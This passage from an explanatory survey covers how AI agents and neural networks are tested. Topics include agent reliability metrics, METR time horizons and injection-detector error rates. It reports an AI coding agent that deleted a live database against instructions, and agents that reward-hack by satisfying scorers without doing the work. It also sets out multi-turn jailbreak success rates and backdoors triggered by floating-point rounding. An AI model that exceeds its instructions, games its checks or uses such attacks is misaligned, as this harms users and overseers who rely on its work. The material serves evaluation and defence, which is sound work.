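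Unfamiliar subjects caused different errors in different detectors. DistilBERT caught only 44% of attacks phrased in the vocabulary of programming but blocked few harmless texts about code. The word-frequency detector caught 97% of attacks in legal language but also blocked 25% of harmless legal texts. A single score for performance on new subjects would hide whether a detector misses attacks or blocks harmless texts. The high error rates for changed formats, such as text wrapped in the notation that programs use to exchange data, arose partly because Shire and Kim made these cases from harmless texts that were already difficult.

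Even a small rate of false alarms is a burden when attacks are rare. DeBERTa's alarms are correct 89% of the time if one text in ten is an attack, but only 7% of the time if one in a thousand is. In the second case, staff face about 13 false alarms for every real one. For agents, the errors also accumulate over a task. If a detector wrongly blocks 1.2% of ordinary documents and its errors are independent, an agent that reads ten of them has about an 88% chance of having none blocked. If all ten are security-related and the detector wrongly blocks 31% of such documents, the chance is about 2%.

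## Testing systems that act over many steps

An agent may need dozens of steps to finish one task, and it can go wrong at any of them. If each step succeeds with probability s, errors are independent and the agent never repairs one, its chance of completing n steps is

$$P(\text{success over } n \text{ steps})=s^{n}.$$

If every step must succeed and failures are independent, an agent that succeeds at 99% of steps will complete 82% of 20-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. To complete 90% of 100-step tasks, it would need to succeed at about 99.9% of steps.

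### Dependent errors and repairs

Both assumptions fail in practice. Errors cluster on hard tasks, so they are not independent. Suppose an agent makes no errors on 90% of its tasks and gets 90% of the steps right on the rest. Its average is still 99% per step, but it finishes 90% of 100-step tasks instead of the 37% expected if errors were independent.

Errors can also become more frequent as a task goes on. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Bing Chat behaved erratically in long conversations during its 2023 preview. Microsoft responded by limiting their length. An agent with a 1% error rate at each step has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. If the rate rises to 2% for the last 50 steps, that chance falls to 22%.

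Agents also repair some of their mistakes, for example by reading an error message and trying another command. If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a 2025 paper from the AI evaluation organisation METR, attributes recent progress on long tasks mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Some errors cannot be repaired, however. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

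Multiplying per-step scores therefore predicts performance poorly. Testers have to run whole tasks as long as those the agent will face in use.

### Repeated exposure to attackers

The same arithmetic applies to attacks. If each document that an agent reads has a probability h of hijacking it, the probability of at least one hijack in n documents is

$$1-(1-h)^n.$$

If h, the chance that a document contains an injection and the agent follows it, is 1%, the risk that the agent follows at least one injection is 18% over 20 documents and 63% over 100. A defence that cuts h to 0.1% lowers the risk over 100 documents to about 10%, but the risk still reaches 63% over 1,000.

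Independence is doubtful here too. If an attacker puts the same text on 100 pages, an agent that ignores it once will probably ignore it again, so the total risk is below the 63% that independence would give. An attacker who varies the text gains more from each extra page. Correcting a hijack afterwards helps less than correcting an ordinary error, because the agent usually can't recall money or files it has already sent. To judge the danger, a buyer needs to know both the attack success rate per task, from a benchmark such as AgentDojo, and how many documents the agent will read.

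### Success at least once and success every time

A test with one run per task cannot distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails at random. Testers therefore run each task several times and report one or both of two measures. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. If the agent succeeds on task t with probability pₜ and there are T tasks,

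$$\text{pass@}k=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-p_t)^k\big],\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^{\,k}.$$

Pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, is useful to a programmer who can test five versions of a program and keep the one that works. A company whose agent decides on refunds needs a high pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, because two customers with the same claim should get the same answer.

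The three invented systems below all succeed in 80% of runs.

| System | Success rate per task | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80% on every task | 99.97% | 33% |
| D | 100% on half of the tasks, 60% on the rest | 99.5% | 54% |
| E | 100% on four fifths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% |

Raising the average to the fifth power gives 33%, which is correct for C but too low for D and E. For a given average, pass^k is lowest when every task has the same success rate. System E is the easiest to manage if staff can recognise the tasks it always fails, because they can do those themselves. System C may fail on any task, so staff would have to check everything.

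Testers also have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs on a task, an unbiased estimate for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With four successes in five runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 6/10, or 60%. Squaring the observed 80% would give 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average. To estimate pass^5, testers need at least five runs per task, and with exactly five, a task counts as a success only if every run succeeds.

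Real agents can be closer to E than to C. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so pass^6 would be about 33% and pass@6 about 67%. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would have a pass^6 of 2% and a pass@6 of 98%.

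### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University defined twelve metrics to measure more than whether an agent repeats its successes. They based the metrics on four properties from safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Each metric ranges from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Property | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | How far each task's success rate is from 50% |
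| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same types of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same sequence |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and other resources vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change, divided by normal accuracy |
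| | Prompts | Accuracy on reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the expected calibration error |
| | Discrimination | AUC of the agent's confidence, with its own successes as the positive cases |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the tasks with violations |

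For outcome consistency, p̂ₜ is the observed success rate on task t:

$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2.$$

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If the score used true success rates instead of observed ones, systems C, D and E would score 0.36, 0.52 and 1. With only five runs, chance inflates the score. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0, because five runs can never split evenly between successes and failures.

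The two action metrics can give different scores for the same runs. Suppose an agent searches, opens a booking and issues a refund in one run, but opens the booking before searching in another. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so the mix scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of three positions, so the order scores 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. For resources, the researchers divide the standard deviation of each quantity by its mean, average these ratios and raise e to the negative of that average. If money were the only resource measured, an agent with an average cost of $1 and a standard deviation of $0.50 would score 0.61.

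The robustness ratios cannot exceed 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% on reworded instructions scores 0.75, and an agent whose accuracy rises scores 1.

The predictability metrics use the agent's own estimate of its success. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help staff decide which results to check. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell good results from bad ones.

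For safety, a language model judges each violation as low, medium or high in severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The worst violation in a task sets the severity of that task. The two metrics combine into

$$R_{\text{safety}}=1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}}),$$

which is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, the average of the other three properties, because a good average could conceal rare disasters. Their safety score is an average as well, though. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%.

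### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, and the researchers used the 165 in its validation set. τ-bench simulates customer service, and an agent succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24.

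Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words, so any remaining variation came from causes such as rounding and server load. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write five rewordings of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. Another test changed the format of the data, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

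Reliability improved only slightly over about two years, while accuracy rose substantially. Gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The individual metrics moved differently:

- Outcome consistency remained low, and agents repeated the mix of actions more closely than their order.
- Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models.
- Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.
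- Recent models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.
- Most models scored near the maximum on faults and changed formats, but rewording reduced accuracy by very different amounts.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. The formula for outcome consistency may also explain part of the effect, since a model that fails every time gets a perfect score. If a model's success rate on every task improves from 20% to 60%, its score falls from 0.36 to 0.04, but an improvement from 80% to 95% raises the score from 0.36 to 0.81. The metric therefore depends on accuracy more than the researchers intend, and it is most useful for comparing agents with similar accuracy.

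The high scores on faults also don't necessarily show that the agents handle errors well. The researchers introduce a fault into 20% of tool calls, but in their published pseudocode, the test program itself then tries up to three times to recover, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail 10.5% of the time, so the agent would encounter an error on only about 2% of calls.

Some of the loss from rewording may come from changes in meaning. In one example, a traveller's "3 checked bags" become three bags that she has with her, so an agent that books no checked bags has arguably followed its instructions. This example comes from a stronger setting than the one used for the main results.

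Mistakes in the benchmark can distort reliability scores too. Rabanser and colleagues found that almost every agent scored better on predictability and safety on the 26 airline tasks without mistakes than on all 50. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and reports high confidence looks overconfident.

The researchers acknowledge several limits. They used two benchmarks and only one scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps) for each. A language model judged safety and may have made mistakes. Turning off randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they are with the settings that maximise accuracy. The τ-bench results also rest on only 26 tasks. At 80% accuracy, the choice of tasks alone could produce a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

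Rabanser and colleagues deliberately exclude attacks. The faults in their tests occur at random, whereas an attacker would choose the worst moment and the most damaging false reply. An agent could therefore score well on all twelve metrics and still follow every prompt injection it reads.

Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that agents will become reliable on their own as models improve. A model with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. How much consistency matters depends on the use, and in brainstorming, variation is an advantage. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant for someone who reviews its work, but Rabanser and colleagues consider it unacceptable as an autonomous system.

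### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR expresses an agent's ability as a length of time. It measures how long human experts take to complete each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% time horizon is defined the same way. Neither is the length of time the agent can work on its own.

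The 50% and 80% time horizons can be far apart. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's results for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A company that needs an 80% success rate would have to limit GPT-5 to tasks less than a fifth as long. The previous best models had reached 1 hour 50 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%.

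METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time t. If h is the 50% horizon, it has the form

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

GPT-5's two horizons imply a β of about 0.81. If the risk of failure per minute of human time were constant, as in the calculation at the start of this section, the 80% horizon would be 44 minutes instead of 25. GPT-5 thus fails more often on short tasks than that model predicts and less often on long ones, which suggests that length is only part of what makes a task hard for an agent.

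Extending the curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about 30 seconds, but METR does not publish figures for that level. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result considerably. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends.

Time horizons measure ability on an uneven scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. For the AI systems, tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are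 tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon lies in this range, where a small gain in ability can lengthen the horizon greatly.

Newer models have longer horizons with wider margins of error. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few tasks long enough to challenge such a model, and it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

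METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and scored much lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. The commentator Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's results predicted. A time horizon is therefore good for comparing agents on similar tasks, but a company should measure success on its own work before it relies on one.

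### Attacks in one message and over a conversation

A user who wants a chatbot to break its rules can also try over several messages. After a refusal, they can rephrase the request, invent a role for the model or split the goal into harmless-looking parts. Tests that use a single message per attack don't cover these follow-up attempts.

In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-message and multi-turn attacks on 15 models whose developers do not release the weights. They sent 2,006 single messages to each model, or 30,090 in all. They also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The percentages below are shares of attacks that succeeded.

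| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

GPT-5.4 did far better than Nova 2 Lite on single-turn tests, but Nova 2 Lite did better in conversations. Single-turn and multi-turn rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models. Turning on reasoning, which makes Grok 4.1 Fast work through a problem before answering, roughly halved its multi-turn rate.

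The success of multi-turn attacks depended more on the model attacked than on the type of attack. Average success rates ranged from 20% for Crescendo, a strategy of gradual escalation, to 30% for role-play. Within each of the five strategies, success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

The lower multi-turn rates for Amazon's three Nova models probably come from the choice of prompts and goals. They are not evidence that conversation protects the models, because an attacker can always open with the best single message and stop there. The best multi-turn attack on a given goal must therefore be at least as good as the best single-turn one. Conley and Chang picked their prompts partly for their high success rates, and they warn that the results describe this collection of attacks, not how often attacks succeed in the real world.

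For other models, the increase may come more from extra attempts than from clever conversation. Five independent attempts at the single-turn rate would succeed at least once 10% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 22% against GPT-5.2 and 88% against Grok without reasoning. These figures are all close to the measured multi-turn rates. For GPT-5.4, the figure would be 13%, about half the measured rate. Five is an arbitrary number, but the calculation suggests that a fairer comparison would give the single-turn attacker as many fresh attempts as the multi-turn attacker gets messages.

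The margins of error are also wider than the number of attacks suggests. Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks, so the margin on a 25% rate is about 4 points if the attacks are independent. But those attacks came from only about 97 conversations per model, an average of 4.8 per conversation. If attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the margin could approach 9 points. That would not affect the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, but it makes the order of models with similar rates uncertain.

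Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the result. According to SC Media, a security news site, Cisco concluded that protection has to move outside the model, to measures such as runtime guardrails and monitoring. Cisco's *Shields up*, a guide for its customers, also describes collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies whose models it tested. These interests do not make the measurements wrong, but Conley and Chang relied on success labels from Cisco's own evaluation process without rechecking them. They also tested the models without the instructions and filters that a finished product normally has. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that an earlier Cisco study of eight models with public weights found multi-turn success rates two to ten times as high as single-turn ones.

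### Scoring the whole trajectory

An agent's trajectory is the full record of a run, including what it read, which tools it called and what they returned. Many benchmarks score only the outcome. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller already knows the booking number. A test that checks only the final state of the database would count this as a success, but a stranger who guessed a booking number could get a booking changed the same way.

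Looking at another customer's record or sending data to an outside address may leave no trace in the final database at all. To catch such actions, testers need a stricter definition of success:

$$\text{strict success}=\mathbf 1[\text{goal reached}]\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[\text{step } i \text{ permitted}].$$

In an invented test of 1,000 runs, the results might look like this:

| | No violation | Violation |
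|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | 740 | 60 |
| Goal missed | 170 | 30 |

The agent scores 80% under outcome scoring and 74% under strict scoring. Two thirds of the violations occurred in runs that count as successes under outcome scoring, so a tester who investigated only the failures would miss them.

Reviewers can also use the record to find successes that the agent did not earn. On a benchmark with public answers, an agent may look up the solution online. In software tasks, it may satisfy the scoring program without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for signs of this in its runs, and several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. METR also checks whether the agent had enough computing budget, since a failure for lack of budget would be weak evidence of what the agent can do.

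If testers score trajectories by requiring the agent to follow one reference solution step by step, they will fail agents that found another good route. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often take similar actions in a different order, which is usually harmless. Testers can instead write down the restrictions that matter, such as "verify the caller's identity before opening the account". A short program can check that rule by comparing the positions of two tool calls.

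Other rules, such as not misleading a customer, require judgement. Testers often use a language model to judge whether a run broke such a rule, although an injection may fool this judge too. Even without an attack, the judge's false alarms can outnumber the real violations it finds, as with injection detectors. Suppose 1% of runs contain a violation, and the judge flags 90% of these and 2% of clean runs. It will flag 2.9% of all runs, nearly three times the true rate, and only 31% of its flags will be correct.

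Testers can correct the total if they know how often the judge errs. With a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the true violation rate is

$$v=\frac{\text{flagged share}-f}{d-f}.$$

In the example, this gives a violation rate of (2.88 − 2)/(90 − 2), or 1%. But if testers wrongly believe that the false-alarm rate is 2.5%, they will calculate 0.4% and underestimate the violation rate by more than half. For rare but serious violations, people therefore have to read the flagged runs and a sample of the unflagged ones.

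## Proving properties of a neural network

A failed attack search does not prove that a network is safe. For some networks, a program known as a verifier can settle the question with a mathematical proof. The proof covers every input in a stated set D, whether or not anyone has tried it:

$$\forall x\in D:\; f(x)\in P.$$

Here P is the set of acceptable outputs. For example, D might contain every version of a tissue image in which no brightness value changes by more than 2 steps out of 255, and P every output that gives "tumour" the highest score. If a network labels 600 of 1,000 test images correctly and a verifier proves that no permitted change alters those labels, its robust accuracy on the test set is at least 60%.

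### Bounds for a network of two neurons

Most of the networks that verifiers handle consist largely of ReLU neurons. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Two such neurons are enough to show how a verifier works:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad -1\le x\le 1.$$

Suppose a developer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. This is true because y is the distance of x from zero and lies between 0 and 1. Nobody could see this by inspecting a network with thousands of neurons, so verifiers use bound propagation, which calculates bounds one layer at a time.

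Its simplest form uses intervals. Each of the two neurons has an output between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the verifier cannot prove the property. The bound is too loose because the intervals do not record that both neurons receive the same x. For y to equal 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

The verifier can then split the problem at x = 0 and calculate the bounds again for each half:

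| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

In both halves y is at most 1, which proves the property. Researchers call this method branch and bound. If the developer had asked for a proof that y never exceeds 0.8, the verifier would eventually have found a counterexample such as x = 0.9.

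Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Instead of an interval, the verifier can enclose each neuron between two straight lines. If the neuron's input z ranges from a negative value l to a positive value u, then

$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

In the example, the upper lines are (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They add up to 1 for every x, so the verifier proves that y is at most 1 without a split.

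A verifier is free to choose the slope α of the lower line. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) in two neurons and subtracts one from the other always outputs 0. With α = 0 or α = 1, the lines give an upper bound of 1 on the output, but with α = 0.5 the bound falls to 0.5. Some verifiers therefore adjust the slopes automatically to get the tightest bound. In this example, even the best slope leaves a gap between the bound and the true output, but splitting the range of x at zero closes it.

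### Soundness, completeness and cost

Interval bounds, used correctly, are sound, meaning that the verifier never declares a false statement proven, but they are not complete, since they leave some true statements undecided. Branch and bound makes the method complete for ReLU networks by splitting the input set into pieces. Once every neuron is on a known side of zero, the network is a linear function on that piece, and the verifier can compute its exact range. A program that declared a property proven whenever an attack failed would always reach a decision, but it would not be sound.

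Complete methods can take an impractically long time. If n neurons could fall on either side of zero, there may be 2ⁿ pieces to check. The networks in ACAS Xu, an old test case from aircraft collision avoidance, have only 300 neurons each, but 2³⁰⁰ is about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds eliminate most pieces early, and a neuron that stays on one side of zero throughout D needs no split. But because the problem is NP-hard, some cases remain slow for every known method.

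A network's size is only a rough guide to how hard it is to verify. A verifier can also split the inputs, and the number of boxes to check grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of 5 inputs gives 32 boxes, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 brightness values in a small image gives 2³⁰⁷². A large network with few inputs may therefore be easier to verify than a small one with many. Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that more of its neurons can fall on either side of zero, which makes the same property harder to prove.

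### VNN-COMP

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes an edition with seven competing tools, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones. A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it. Each benchmark contains many instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

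A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong result and gets nothing if it runs out of time. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only if the guess has more than a 15 in 16 chance of being right. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, so the highest possible total on the regular track is 1,600.

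| Tool | Score | Counterexamples found | Properties proven | Errors, strict check | Errors, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,082 | 1,493 | none listed | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,055 | 1,382 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,018 | 1,074 | none listed | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 946 | 926 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 354 | 747 | none listed | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 786 | 810 | none listed | none listed |
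| SobolBox | 593.3 | 317 | 1,122 | 55 | 437 |

The first three columns of figures come from the strict check. An "error" is an incorrect result or a claimed violation without a counterexample. The best tools have converged on branch and bound with linear bounds, run on graphics processors.

SobolBox's 437 errors partly reflect how it works. It samples many inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs and reports a property as proven if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The error count also depends on how the organisers check counterexamples. Some counterexamples broke the property on one machine but not on another because of tiny rounding differences, so the organisers published a second set of results that accepts a violation within a tolerance of 0.000001. Under this rule, SobolBox's errors rose by 382 and its count of proven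 properties fell by the same number, to 740, so the additional errors were claimed proofs that newly accepted counterexamples contradicted.

The other four tools' additional errors match their lost proofs in the same way. Some of those proofs may have been correct, since a tolerance can allow a counterexample that does not quite violate the property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule for the following year. A tool can still earn full points for a counterexample whose output falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001, but only an exact violation can now discredit another tool's proof.

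A false proof goes unnoticed if every tool overlooks the counterexample. Two benchmarks guard against this by using problems whose answers are known in advance. Every instance in the 2025 version of SoundnessBench contains a hidden counterexample, so any claimed proof probably came from a bug. SAT ReLU turns 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, into networks. In the longer term, Kaulen and colleagues want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

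The 2026 edition had 13 tools, 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks, and 3,618 instances. α,β-CROWN won again. vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, came second. With checkable proofs, users would not have to trust a verifier's code, whether a person or an AI wrote it. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that tries an attack and then straight-line bounds without any splitting, still finished ninth.

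### Network sizes and timeouts

The benchmarks differ greatly in scale. The time limits below are averages where they vary between instances.

| Benchmark (2026) | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds |
| ViT, image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
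| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| cGAN, image generation | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 17 minutes |
| VGGNet16, image classification | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 minutes |

The tools cannot necessarily verify a network in this list against every realistic change. For example, some of the VGGNet16 properties let only a single pixel vary. The image transformers have two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. Even VGGNet16 is far smaller than a language model with billions of parameters. For larger networks, researchers often use statistical certificates, such as those from randomized smoothing, which hold with a stated probability.

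The share of instances that a tool solves is also a poor estimate of how many ordinary images it could verify. The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out images that a basic method could already verify. For the transformers, images that an attack could break were also left out, so mostly cases of intermediate difficulty remained.

Timeouts leave the robustness of a network uncertain. For a new benchmark in 2026, Kaulen trained networks to be easy to verify and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes limited to 2/255, one network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, and 6.58% of the images timed out. A wider version had a lower certified accuracy of 60.28%, but 14.33% of the images timed out. If the timeouts all involve correctly labelled images, true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the first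 network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the second, so it is unclear which is more robust.

Across six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts timed out without an answer. Running those attempts one after another would take about 35 days.

Networks that allow proofs also tend to be less accurate. At the larger limit of 8/255, Kaulen's better network had 57.19% clean accuracy and 35.49% certified accuracy. The leading RobustBench model for the same limit has 93.68% clean accuracy, so requiring a proof currently means accepting much lower accuracy on ordinary images.

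### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network as a calculation with exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so a computer that works from left to right gets

$$2^{24}+1-2^{24}=0,\qquad 2^{24}-2^{24}+1=1.$$

In 64-bit arithmetic, both sums equal 1. The result of a calculation can therefore depend on its precision and the order of its terms.

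Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can invalidate proofs. They took images that a complete verifier, MIPVerify, had declared robust, and darkened each one until the verifier could only just prove it robust. They then found the permitted version of each image that came closest to changing the label, and altered its pixels by tiny random amounts until rounding errors changed the label. They tested 64 images with five ways of running the networks on ordinary and graphics processors, and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The attack succeeded half the time against one fast method of calculation that makes larger rounding errors.

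CROWN, an incomplete verifier, did not certify any of the darkened handwritten digits because its looser bounds acted as a safety margin. That margin did not help when Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves. They reject proving robustness for a slightly larger set of changes as a fix, since an attacker who controls the network can make the rounding errors larger too.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, took this further by hiding backdoors in networks that recognise handwritten digits. The trigger is the computer that runs the network, rather than something in the input, as is usual in a poisoned model. A neuron calculates a sum like the one above, and the result switches the harmful behaviour on or off. One network labelled 98.11% of test digits correctly in one precision and 0.11% in the other. Another, run on the same type of graphics processor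 with the same software, labelled 0.11% correctly when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten.

The researchers ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on networks with these backdoors. All ten configurations missed a backdoor triggered by precision and the most difficult of three backdoors triggered by the order of addition. Six missed the second most difficult, and none missed the easiest. The most difficult backdoor never became active in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, but Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still cover every order a complex system might use, because nobody can list them all.

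Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact mathematical network, from practical soundness, which concerns the running program. A proof in exact arithmetic does not provide practical soundness, because no ordinary computer runs the exact network. Bound propagation would be practically sound if it used the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the deployed program. But graphics processors often add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and Szász and colleagues offer no verifier that handles this variation. The attack matters most to people who download a network from a stranger and accept it because a verifier approved it.

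### Certificates that allow for rounding

A practical method for a limited class of networks appeared in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026). It starts from a simple kind of certificate. The margin m(x) is the gap between the scores of the winning class and a rival, and the Lipschitz constant L limits how fast that gap can change as the image changes. If the winner leads by 2 points and L is 5, the lead can shrink by at most 1.5 within a distance of 0.3, so the label is safe. Murray's version adds an allowance E for rounding, both at the image itself and at every other image within the distance ε:

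$$m(x)>L\,\varepsilon+E.$$

The extra term is necessary because rounding can change a score by a fixed amount, however close two images are, and no value of L accounts for that. To show the danger, Murray tested an earlier certifier that is formally proved correct and calculates with exact fractions. On ordinary networks, false certificates appeared only at distances of about 0.000002 or less, and a search at the usual distances found none. Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled the effect in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, the search found a nearby image that the network labelled differently. Similar changes to networks for clothing and CIFAR-10 images produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

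Allowing for rounding reduces the number of images that pass. The table gives the share of test cases that are correctly classified and certified. For the last column, Murray ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment to measure its rounding errors more closely.

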